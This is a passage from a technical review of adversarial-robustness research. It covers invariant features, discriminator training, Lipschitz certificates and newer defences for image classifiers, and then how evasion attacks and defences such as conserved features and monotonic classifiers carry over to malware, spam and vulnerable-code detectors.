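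Stalder and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from gradient masking by the filter. The advantage was especially large for ℓ2 changes and for budgets above 8/255, neither of which the network had trained on. To test for masking, they wrote an attack that computes gradients through the filtered image without the noise. The extra advantage at large budgets disappeared, but the system remained more robust than the network alone. They conclude that a substantial part of the improvement is real.

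Their attack treats the filtered image as the average of what the classifier receives. This is only approximately true, because noise changes the brightness of neighbouring pixels and therefore the weights a bilateral filter gives them. The attacker needs the average gradient, which even an exact average image would not necessarily give. Stalder and colleagues also acknowledge that masking weakens the PGD attack used in training, which is the same problem that undermined adversarial training with thermometer encoding.

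## Can a classifier learn features that an attack leaves unchanged?

A developer can also restrict which patterns the classifier uses. Let h be the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, from which the remaining layers compute the scores. The features are invariant if

h(x + δ) = h(x) for every change δ the attacker may make.

If no attack within the budget can change the features a classifier uses, none can change its answer. The features must also keep enough information to tell the classes apart. A map that turns every image into the number 7 is unaffected by attacks, but it is useless because its output is the same for every class.

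If an attacker can change every pixel value by a small amount, no feature map can stay unchanged under attack for every possible input and still distinguish between classes. An attacker limited to 8/255 per value can't turn a frog into a ship in one step, but 32 such steps can turn any image into any other. If no single step alters the features, the full sequence doesn't either, so the frog and the ship have identical features. Exact invariance is therefore useful only against more restricted attackers, such as one who can only brighten the whole image evenly. Against attackers who can change each pixel separately, a developer has to settle for features that stay the same around real images, or for features that change slowly as the image changes.

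### Training a second network to detect the attack

Several methods train the classifier against a discriminator, a second network that uses the classifier's features to predict whether an input was clean or adversarial. If the discriminator predicts well, the attack has detectably changed the features, and training penalises the classifier.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, give the discriminator the classifier's scores z. With s recording whether the input was clean or adversarial, the classifier C and the discriminator D share one objective:

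min_C max_D E[−log q_C(z|x)] − γ · E[−log q_D(s|z)].

The first term is the classification loss on clean and adversarial images. The second is the discriminator's loss, which training the discriminator lowers and training the classifier raises. The number γ sets how much this contest counts. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Take clean images and PGD examples, hold the classifier fixed, and train the discriminator to tell them apart.
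2. After several such batches, hold the discriminator fixed and train the classifier to label a new batch correctly while raising the discriminator's loss.

In the final version, the penalty in step 2 covers only the adversarial images, because penalising both kinds made accuracy fluctuate during training.

Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal solution, if it exists, is an accurate classifier whose scores carry no information about whether an attack took place. However, scores can meet that second condition without being invariant to the attack. Suppose an attack gave every frog the scores of a typical ship and every ship the scores of a typical frog. With equal numbers of both, the overall mix of scores would stay the same, so the discriminator could not detect the attack even though every label was wrong. Only the classification loss on adversarial examples, which is ordinary adversarial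 training, rules this out.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD examples only | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| Clean and PGD examples | 83.7% | 43.5% |
| GanDef | 84.1% | 45.6% |
| GanDef, with the discriminator also used as a detector | 64.0% | 73.6% |

Training with the discriminator scored about two points higher than training on the same mixture without it, but plain PGD training was still more robust. GanDef normally discards the discriminator after training, so a white-box attack on the classifier is the right test, although 20 steps of PGD is a mild attack.

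The last row is less reliable because Liu and colleagues report no attack aimed at both networks. The discriminator is still in use for that row, so an attack can also fail because the discriminator flags it. The detector also rejects many clean images. Even if these figures are accurate, it beats PGD training overall only when more than 41.7% of inputs are adversarial.

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, apply the discriminator to internal features instead of the final scores. They borrow from domain adaptation, which helps a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as photographs, to work on another, such as drawings. Here the two kinds of data, or domains, are clean and adversarial images. The loss is

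L_clean + λ · L_adv − r · (D_clean + D_adv).

L_clean and L_adv are the classification losses on the two domains, and D_clean and D_adv are the discriminator's losses. L_adv can use the true labels, or it can compare the outputs for the clean and altered images, as TRADES does.

A gradient reversal layer between the features and the discriminator lets a single update train both. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation. The update therefore improves the discriminator while making the features less useful to it. The weight r starts small and grows as the classifier's training stabilizes.

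Levi and colleagues support the method with a bound from domain adaptation. It limits the loss on adversarial images partly by the discrepancy between the two domains, defined as

max over h, h′ of |L_clean(h, h′) − L_adv(h, h′)|,

where L(h, h′) is the average disagreement between two classifiers on one domain. If no pair of classifiers disagrees much more on adversarial images than on clean ones, good performance on clean images carries over better.

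They tested the finished classifiers with AutoAttack, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and report higher clean and robust accuracy than other forms of adversarial training on four data sets. AutoAttack is a suitable test because the finished classifier doesn't use the discriminator and contains no randomness. The method refines adversarial training rather than replacing it, because it still needs adversarial examples at every step.

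### Features shared by different attacks

A discriminator trained on one attack may be no guide to another. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) therefore trains on several kinds of attack and tries to remove whatever distinguishes them. An encoder E turns the image into features, a decoder G rebuilds a clean picture from them, and an existing classifier labels G(E(x)). Training has five parts:

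1. Generate adversarial examples with two different attacks.
2. Train an attack discriminator to identify the attack from the encoder's features.
3. Train the encoder to make the discriminator give every attack the same probability.
4. Push the features from each attack towards the same Gaussian distribution.
5. Train the decoder to reproduce the clean image, with another discriminator penalising pictures that look artificial.

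The encoder's loss combines three quantities:

reconstruction error + α · attack-identification penalty + β · JSD(P, Q).

P is the distribution of the features and Q is the Gaussian. The last term, called the normalisation term, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. This term is for attacks that the developer did not use in training. Two training attacks may resemble each other, and features that fail to separate them could still shift under a very different attack. Removing the term made the defence noticeably worse against an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their brightness.

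On CIFAR-10, a version trained on two forms of PGD reduced the error rate from 100% to 38.9% under AutoAttack and from 100% to 36.8% under the pixel-moving attack. But those attacks targeted only the classifier, not the encoder or decoder.

The adaptive tests in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* gave worse results. BPDA, which treats the cleaning step as returning its input unchanged, raised the CIFAR-10 error rate to 60.8%. This probably understates the weakness, because BPDA is meant for steps without useful gradients, whereas the encoder and decoder are ordinary networks that an attacker can differentiate exactly. On MNIST, BPDA caused errors on only 24.7% of images, while PGD with access to the whole defence succeeded on 58.5% in one setting and 99.95% in another, even though it had the harder task of producing a chosen label.

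### Limiting how quickly the scores can change

Learned invariance depends on the attacks that training happened to include. A guarantee requires a limit that holds for every input, and such a limit can be built into the network. A network's score function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

for every pair of inputs. The scores may change, but never by more than L times the change in the image. As Brau and colleagues explain in their review of ten years of such networks, this turns the gap between the two highest scores into a certificate. No ℓ2 change smaller than

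R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer. The √2 covers the worst case, in which a change lowers the leading score and raises its rival equally. If each moves by a, the gap closes by 2a, while the list of scores as a whole moves only √2 · a. With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 for "frog" and 1.2 for "ship", R is 0.8/1.41, or about 0.57.

Almost any ordinary network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but developers rarely know a useful value for it. A linear layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, and the usual activation functions don't stretch it. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network. With 20 layers that can each double a distance, this product is about a million, so a gap of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

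Designers therefore keep the limit of every layer at 1. One way is to add the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the training loss for each weight matrix W. It is zero when W only rotates or reflects its input, which preserves all distances. In practice, training brings W close to this condition without quite reaching it, so the limit isn't exact.

Most current methods instead compute W from freely adjustable numbers θ, using a formula that always gives a valid matrix. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its largest singular value. Another is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives a rotation. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, θ − θᵀ contains one free number a, and W rotates the input by the angle a, so every value of a gives a valid matrix. A newer group of methods changes the training algorithm so that each update moves directly from one valid matrix to another.

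The limit alone does not make a classifier useful, since a network that always returns the same scores satisfies it too. Training must also create large gaps between the scores. One loss that does this is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M),

where M is the true label's score minus the highest other score. The loss falls to zero once the image has a certificate for radius ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, that takes a gap of 0.71. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra "uncertain" label whose score is the second-highest score plus √2 · L · ε. If a real label still wins, the answer is certified.

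Brau and colleagues show that a large gap alone does not make a classifier robust. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 was enough to close it. A Lipschitz-bounded network's answer was guaranteed to stay the same for ℓ2 changes up to 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34.

Certifying a prediction takes one pass through a Lipschitz-bounded network, whereas randomised smoothing commonly takes about 100,000 passes. Both methods limit how fast the classifier's output can change as the input changes. If smoothing uses Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Smoothing can be applied to any existing classifier, but a Lipschitz-bounded network has to be designed and trained to keep its bound.

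A network's certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that it both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound.

### Where the guarantee is limited

A certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. The usual radii are also small. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which requires a score gap of about 2.46 when L is 1.

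More data helps, as it does in adversarial training. According to Brau and colleagues, generated images have raised certified robust accuracy by up to eight percentage points, and one study on CIFAR-10 found that each doubling of the training set added about five. At that rate, each further gain of five points requires adding twice as much data as the previous one.

The method also doesn't suit transformers, whose attention layers have no Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input by one another. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They don't rank the convolutional designs, because the best choice depends on memory, computation and the target radius.

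Software errors can invalidate a certificate even when the theorem behind it is correct. A common algorithm for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so if the algorithm stops early, it underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the reference program for GloRo. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although for many of them an attack could find adversarial examples within that distance.

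### Flattening small variations

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024, modifies a trained network to suppress small variations of internal features around their means. The idea is that these variations carry little information about the class, but an attacker can combine their many small effects.

The simplest filter of this kind replaces any value close to the mean with the mean and leaves other values alone. If a feature follows a bell curve and the filter covers one standard deviation on either side of the mean, a small change disappears for about 68% of images. But a value near the edge of the filtered range can jump by a whole standard deviation, so the average effect of a small push in one direction falls by only about 20%. This is better than rounding evenly spread pixel values, which gave no average reduction, because fewer values lie near the edges than near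 the mean.

The MeanSparse classifier scores 75.28% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 1.6 points above the next score, which is consistent with a modest benefit. However, the filter has a gradient of zero near the mean, so a standard attack may miss some of the remaining weaknesses. An attack that ignores the filter when computing gradients would be a more demanding test.

### A network of oscillators

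In September 2026, a network trained without any adversarial examples reached a similar score. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, build it from artificial oscillators. Each oscillator is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows' relative directions carry the information. At every step, an arrow x changes by

Δx = Ωx + Proj(y + Σ J x′).

Ω gives the arrow its own learned rotation, y is a push from the image, and the sum adds the pull of neighbouring arrows x′ with learned strengths J. Proj removes the part of the push that points along the arrow, leaving only the part that turns it. The network then rescales the arrow to length 1. The network has three layers, each taking three such steps. Since neighbouring arrows pull one another towards consistent directions, they may correct a disturbance that affects only a few of them.

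Before learning any labels, the network learns to predict the features of one altered copy of an image from another altered copy. The table shows the effect of each ingredient on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack is the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, because the oscillators start in random directions.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack with averaging |
|---|---|---|
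| ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 with the prediction task | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| Oscillators | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Oscillators with the prediction task | 86.8% | 76.6% |
| The same, with arrows in four dimensions instead of two | 92.1% | 0.03% |

Training took about 1/358 of the computation used to train Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. The robustness would be remarkable if real, because undefended networks normally have almost none.

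Habibi and colleagues also tested the oscillator network against PGD with 100 steps, which left 76.1% accuracy, and the black-box Square Attack, which left 81.8%. They take the Square Attack result as a good sign, since a black-box attack should be weaker than one that uses gradients. But PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to the oscillator network reduced its accuracy to 70.6%, six points below its score under AutoAttack. This means AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples. When a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, it is a standard warning sign of masked gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

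The 70.6% is therefore a better upper bound than the headline score, and it could fall further if an image counted as robust only when every attack on it failed. An earlier randomised defence also did well under AutoAttack with averaging, but then failed against an attack designed for it.

Results also varied between training runs. Two runs with the same listed settings scored 75.9% and 30.1%. A version whose arrows start in fixed directions scored 76.8%. Testing that version with the standard AutoAttack would make its score directly comparable with the leaderboard. Planting adversarial examples would show whether the attack can find them.

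### When a classifier ignores too much

Even perfect invariance can cause errors, because a change to an input can alter its true label but leave the classifier's answer the same. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues developed it in 2020.

For example, adding a short bar of nine white pixels to the top of a handwritten "1" turns it into a "7". The ℓ2 size of this change is √9, or 3. Changing each of the image's 784 pixels by 0.107 has about the same ℓ2 size but leaves the digit easy to read. A classifier that ignores every change up to size 3 will withstand the faint noise, but it will also label the 7 as a "1", even though its certificate for that radius is valid.

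The usual test, robust accuracy, would count the classifier's unchanged answer of "1" as a success, because it compares the answer for the altered image with the true label of the original.

An ℓ∞ budget leads to the same problem. Some adversarially trained MNIST networks learned to ignore any brightness below 0.3. If someone draws the top bar of the 7 at a brightness of 0.29, a person can probably still see it against the black background, but such a network would treat the picture as a "1".

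No single radius avoids both kinds of error for every image. A small change is enough to turn some images into another class, while others need a much larger one, and the size needed depends on which pixels change. On CIFAR-10, people no longer recognised the original class in some images attacked at 8/255. A classifier that kept its original answer on those images would gain robust accuracy while disagreeing with people.

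### How many images does a network call a cat?

A classifier that ignores meaningful changes may also give confident labels to images that show nothing. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the class's probability passed 90%. For an undefended network, the resulting images still looked like noise to people.

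They measured the effective number of dimensions of this set with the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

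Larger images showed a similar gap. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, matched "a photo of a bedroom" to images spread over more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The figure was about the same for a caption of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large sets explain adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction lies close to any given image. They illustrate this with ellipsoids placed at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Each dimension that an ellipsoid does not span adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point, so the squared distance was about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions. It was about 50 for those that spanned the whole space.

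Taking square roots reduces these distances to about 22 and 7. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74. The ellipsoids show how extra dimensions bring a class closer, but not why the attacker can reach it.

They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and the search had to move further from random noise to reach them. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the classes with the smallest sets, such as deer (participation ratio 80) and dog (133), produced some samples that people could recognise. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, every class had a ratio of at least 1,397, and none of the samples was recognisable.

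Although the correlation is clear, its cause is unknown. None of the developers had tried to reduce the number of dimensions, so adversarial training may produce both robustness and smaller sets. The measurements also depend on each other. If the search has to move only slightly to reach the set, its samples keep nearly all the variety of the random noise they started from, which gives a high participation ratio. The 90% threshold may add to the difference because it selects a more extreme set for robust networks, which typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to images they classify correctly. A stronger test would train networks to have smaller sets and check whether they became more robust.

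### Do robust networks classify images as people do?

If robust features are the ones people use, networks that resemble human vision should also be harder to attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel) tested this on 144 ImageNet networks. It measured the resemblance with 105 tests, including comparisons with recordings from primate visual cortex and with human answers to difficult pictures, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255.

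A network's average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, and its average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 6%. Neither relation was statistically significant at the largest attack budget. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those on how networks respond to texture. Networks that could recognise objects even after their overall shape had been disrupted tended to be less robust.

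Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first layers imitate the primate visual cortex, because the networks' masked gradients kept AutoAttack from working. Earlier reports that these networks are more robust may therefore be overstated.

The November 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks do not necessarily classify as people do, either. For the pictures made with each of the four classifiers, the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near chance even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way, and even when people said they were certain.

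Each of the four did better on pictures designed to make the other classifiers disagree, agreeing with people 65% to 72% of the time. Among 17 further classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. All 17 ranked near the top of the leaderboard, so the comparison can't show whether robustness improves agreement over a wider range of robust accuracy.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs. Their generated pictures lay outside those regions, where people still had consistent opinions but the training objective did not directly constrain the network's answers. They suggest using classifiers that also model what images of each class look like. In earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, such classifiers predicted people's answers better than ordinary ones,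 but nobody has yet shown this for ImageNet's category boundaries.

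## Do the results carry over to malware, spam and program code?

Most of the results carry over. In security software, as in image classification, ensembles and retraining on adversarial examples tend to work against the attacks their developers tested and fail against others. Invariant features are much more effective than they are on images, because an attacker can only change a malicious file in ways that keep it working.

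### What an attacker can change

Many malware detectors turn a file into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. Each feature is 0 or 1, so it can't change by a small amount. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) point out in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that any change to such a list has an ℓ∞ size of 1, and that the other norms depend only on how many features changed.

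That count is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. An attacker can add any number of instructions that do nothing, while removing a single JavaScript tag may stop the malware from working. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which edit the list of numbers directly, from realizable attacks, which produce a file that still does harm.

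Attackers can usually add content more easily than they can remove it. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message with a positive total. A message that scores 4 gets through if the spammer adds ten harmless words with a weight of −0.5 each, because the total falls to −1. Lowd and Meek demonstrated this "good words" attack more than twenty years ago, and *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the same weakness in current malware detectors. In one case the paper cites, inserted content lowered a PDF detector's malware scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

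### Early defences for spam filters

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for every word changed and the filter's owner for every mistake. They worked out how the spammer could get past an ordinary filter with the smallest penalty, then adjusted the filter to counter that attack. They assumed the spammer was still attacking the old filter, so their work left open what would happen once spammers adapted to the new one.

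In 2006, Globerson and Roweis trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of any K features. Deleting feature i removes y·wᵢ·xᵢ from the margin, so the worst-case margin is

y·(w·x) − (the sum of the K largest values of y·wᵢ·xᵢ).

Training on this margin discourages a classifier from relying on a few heavily weighted features. Suppose two filters both give a spam message a margin of 4. The first gets 3 from a single word and 0.1 from each of ten others, while the second gets 0.4 from each of ten words. If the spammer deletes the word that contributes most to the margin, the first filter's margin drops to 1 and the second's only to 3.6.

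In 2010, Biggio, Fumera and Roli also tried to spread weights evenly, using multiple classifier systems, an older name for ensembles. They trained many linear classifiers, each on a random sample of the messages or a random subset of the features, and combined them. A word that dominates one classifier may be missing from another, so the combined weights can be more even. An average of linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier, so any protection comes from its weights, not from disagreement among its members.

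### Features that malware cannot drop

Tong and colleagues tested four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost record which paths exist in a PDF's internal tree of objects. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size.

The main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each new version on an isolated system to check that the file still does harm, and uses the detector's scores to choose which versions to modify further.

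The researchers retrained the detectors in three ways. One used EvadeML itself, and another used a feature-space attack that could change any feature. The last used the same feature-space attack but barred it from changing conserved features, which an attacker cannot alter on their own without breaking the malware. This attack looks for the feature list x that minimises

f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖², with xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

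Here x_M is the original malicious file's feature list, f is the malware score and λ sets the penalty for changes. Each round of retraining used new attacks on the latest version of the detector. The final test ran EvadeML again on the finished detector. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature-space attack | Same, conserved features fixed |
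|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

The unrestricted feature-space attack probably did poorly on SL2013 and Hidost because it could "disguise" a file by deleting something the malware needs. Training a detector on files that no longer work does little to prepare it for working malware.

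Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features were conserved. One records a script that runs when someone opens the file. Others, such as the path to the document's pages, can be just as common in harmless files, so ordinary feature selection misses them. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick eight features, only three were conserved, and EvadeML easily evaded the resulting detector.

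Using only conserved features makes a detector much less accurate. A detector with only those eight features withstood every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-alarm rate of 4%. Keeping all the features and holding the conserved ones fixed during retraining avoided most of this loss of accuracy. On unaltered files, the retrained SL2013 was nearly as accurate as the original, with a slight drop at very low false-alarm rates.

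Losses are not always this small. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier work in which retraining on adversarial examples drastically increased false alarms.

In most of the tests, detectors retrained on EvadeML missed every example from MalGAN, an unfamiliar attack that only adds features. The detectors retrained with conserved features caught all of MalGAN's examples. MalGAN produced only feature lists, not working PDFs, but Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily add the corresponding objects to a file.

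A conserved feature also helps only if the detector's software can find it. One attack wrote PDF keywords in an alternative encoding that PDFRate's feature extractor did not recognise. A detector that used only conserved features caught none of these files, while one retrained on all features with the conserved ones held fixed caught 98%.

### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A monotonic classifier deals with added content directly. Its malware score f never falls when a feature increases:

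if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Adding content to a file can only turn zeros into ones, so the file's score cannot fall, and a flagged file stays flagged. Certificates for image classifiers hold only within a perturbation budget, but this guarantee holds however much content the attacker adds.

The guarantee depends on choosing suitable features. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sorted the features of Windows programs by how easily an attacker could change them:

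- Features that are hard to change in either direction are safe to use.
- Features that are easy to add but hard to remove, such as imported functions, are also safe.
- Features that are easy to remove but hard to add, such as a trusted company's digital signature, are safe if the detector treats their absence as suspicious.
- Features that are easy to change both ways, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, are unsafe.

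They kept eight of 13 categories, some only in part, and trained boosted decision trees on data from over a million programs. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The training software rejected any split that would give the higher value of a feature a lower score.

The detector caught 62% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier that used all the features. Incer and colleagues call this difference the cost of security. It arose because the detector lacked some useful features and could not treat any added feature as evidence that a program is harmless.

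*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* tries to reduce this drawback by guaranteeing only that insertions cannot make a malicious PDF look benign. Incer and colleagues' rule, by contrast, also makes harmless files look more suspicious as they grow.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) makes a neural network monotonic by allowing no negative weights. It then allows some negative weights to recover accuracy, but the original proof no longer applies to the relaxed network.

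The principle also works for programs that are already running. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies it to logs of a program's behaviour. Each new log line can raise the malware score but never lower it, so a program cannot offset a suspicious action by following it with many harmless ones.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) connects two ways to build a robust detector. A developer can use any classifier with features that are hard for attackers to modify, or a monotonic classifier with features that attackers can only increase. The paper also proves that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust classifier can be interpreted as a monotonic one.

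Herzog and colleagues reported in November 2026 that their Android detector, MalSets, avoids the usual loss of accuracy. They begin by showing that the first layer of an ordinary neural detector adds up contributions from all the features present, which is why harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. MalSets takes a maximum instead. It converts the text of each feature s into a list of numbers φ(s), and for each position c in that list it computes

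r_c = max φ_c(s), over all features s in the app.

A monotonic network then turns these maxima into a malware score. If one suspicious feature contributes 3 and an attacker adds four features that contribute −1 each, their sum falls from 3 to −1 but the maximum stays at 3.

Reading the text also lets MalSets use features that were not in its training data. In the Google Play data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year. A detector with a fixed list of 10,000 features would typically cover little more than a quarter of an app's features. Much of MalSets' accuracy probably comes from this extra information, since a harmless feature still cannot lower any of the maxima.

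MalSets withstood five families of attack, including white-box attacks designed for it, and Herzog and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on unaltered apps. The attacks only added content. Attackers can also remove or obscure features, which the study does not cover. Microsoft likewise notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic malware model.

### Do ensembles work better here?

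Security developers can combine detectors that use different kinds of evidence. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes an ensemble that won the defence track of a malware-evasion competition. It combined a general classifier of Windows programs, a monotonic model and hand-written signatures of known malware families, so an attacker had to evade all three at once. The paper also describes how normalising features, for example by converting counts to shares of the total, can undermine a monotonic model, because adding harmless features then lowers the values of the malicious ones.

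Ensembles of decision trees are common in security. Gradient attacks fail on them because their scores change in steps, but other attacks can still fool them. Kantchelian and colleagues expressed the attack as a set of linear equations and inequalities, so that a standard solver can find the smallest change that fools the ensemble. They tested it on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, not on malware. Boosted trees and random forests had error rates of 0.25% or less on unaltered digits, but were the easiest of all the models to fool under every norm used to measure the change.

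They then hardened the boosted trees with a form of adversarial training. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to mislead the current ensemble as much as possible, and included the altered images with their correct labels. After 1,000 trees, the model had been trained on over 11 million adversarial examples. It made slightly fewer errors on clean digits and had become the hardest model to fool by changing a limited number of pixels, though the solver could no longer prove that it had found the smallest change.

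The hardened model was easier to fool than the original when the attacker's changes were limited in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. This weakness matters less for detectors with yes-or-no features, where the number of changes is the only meaningful norm.

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) reports a broader test of 12 detectors and 15 attacks, using data sets that cover network intrusion, malware and spam links on Twitter. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded on the intrusion data. HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that uses only the detector's final answers.

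| Detector | Fast gradient sign method | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 98.5% | 65.6% |
| Random forest | not applicable | 97.9% |
| Ensemble of tree models | not applicable | 99.7% |
| Ensemble of neural networks and trees | not applicable | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 39.8% |

Mixing neural networks with trees did not produce a robust detector. Whether logistic regression is the most robust model, as Zhang and colleagues say, depends on the norm used to limit the attack. The fast gradient sign method could change every feature by 0.05, while some other attacks could change the features by a total of 1 (the ℓ1 norm), enough for a large change to one feature. Two of those attacks fooled logistic regression 98.4% of the time.

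Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on examples from six attacks, using an automatic search to set each attack's weight. On the intrusion data, this detector withstood 98.2% of attempts by an "adaptive" attack. The figure was 4.9% when all six attacks had equal weight and 3.9% when training used only the strongest attack on each example.

The adaptive attack was a weighted mixture of known attacks. In all 12 comparisons, it achieved exactly the same result as the strongest single attack, so it added nothing to the test. The 98.2% therefore shows resistance to the six attacks used in training but gives little evidence of resistance to new ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their norm-based limits do not reflect how much harder some features are to change than others.

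The evidence for a newer ensemble is weaker. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) trains ten classifiers on different subsets of the features and adds noise to the training data. The method favors features that matter to the original classifier and whose small variations rarely affect its accuracy. For each input, it picks about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their predicted probabilities.

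An attack that always fooled the original classifier, a support vector machine, succeeded 32.5% of the time against the ensemble. The ensemble also raised accuracy on unaltered data from 94.2% to 96.5%. Without random selection, the attack succeeded only 35.6% of the time, so random selection contributed little.

All these results come from 600 artificial data points with ten features, and altered inputs were not required to still work. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried real data or compared the method with other robust designs. They also used only one attack, which was designed for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. An attacker could counter the method's randomness by repeating each query and taking the most common answer.

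### Detectors of vulnerable code

Software projects can use classifiers to look for security flaws in submitted code. An attacker can try to hide a flaw from the classifier by rewriting the code without changing its behaviour. Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NATGVD* with ordinary changes of style, such as negating a condition and swapping the two branches that follow it. They confirmed that all the rewritten files from one of their two data sets compiled, and checked 100 files by hand for changes in behaviour.

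After flawed functions were rewritten, three detectors that analyse a program's structure as a graph missed 33%, 53% and 36% of those they had previously caught. A function counted as missed if any of its rewritten versions went undetected.

A majority vote of the three detectors reduced the rate to 16.9%. If the detectors made mistakes independently at the rates above, the vote would fail about 36% of the time. The observed rate is probably lower because a single rewrite has to fool two detectors, whereas the individual rates can come from different rewrites. But the vote produced 55.9% more false alarms than the third detector alone, an increase that Rath and colleagues consider potentially unacceptable in practice.

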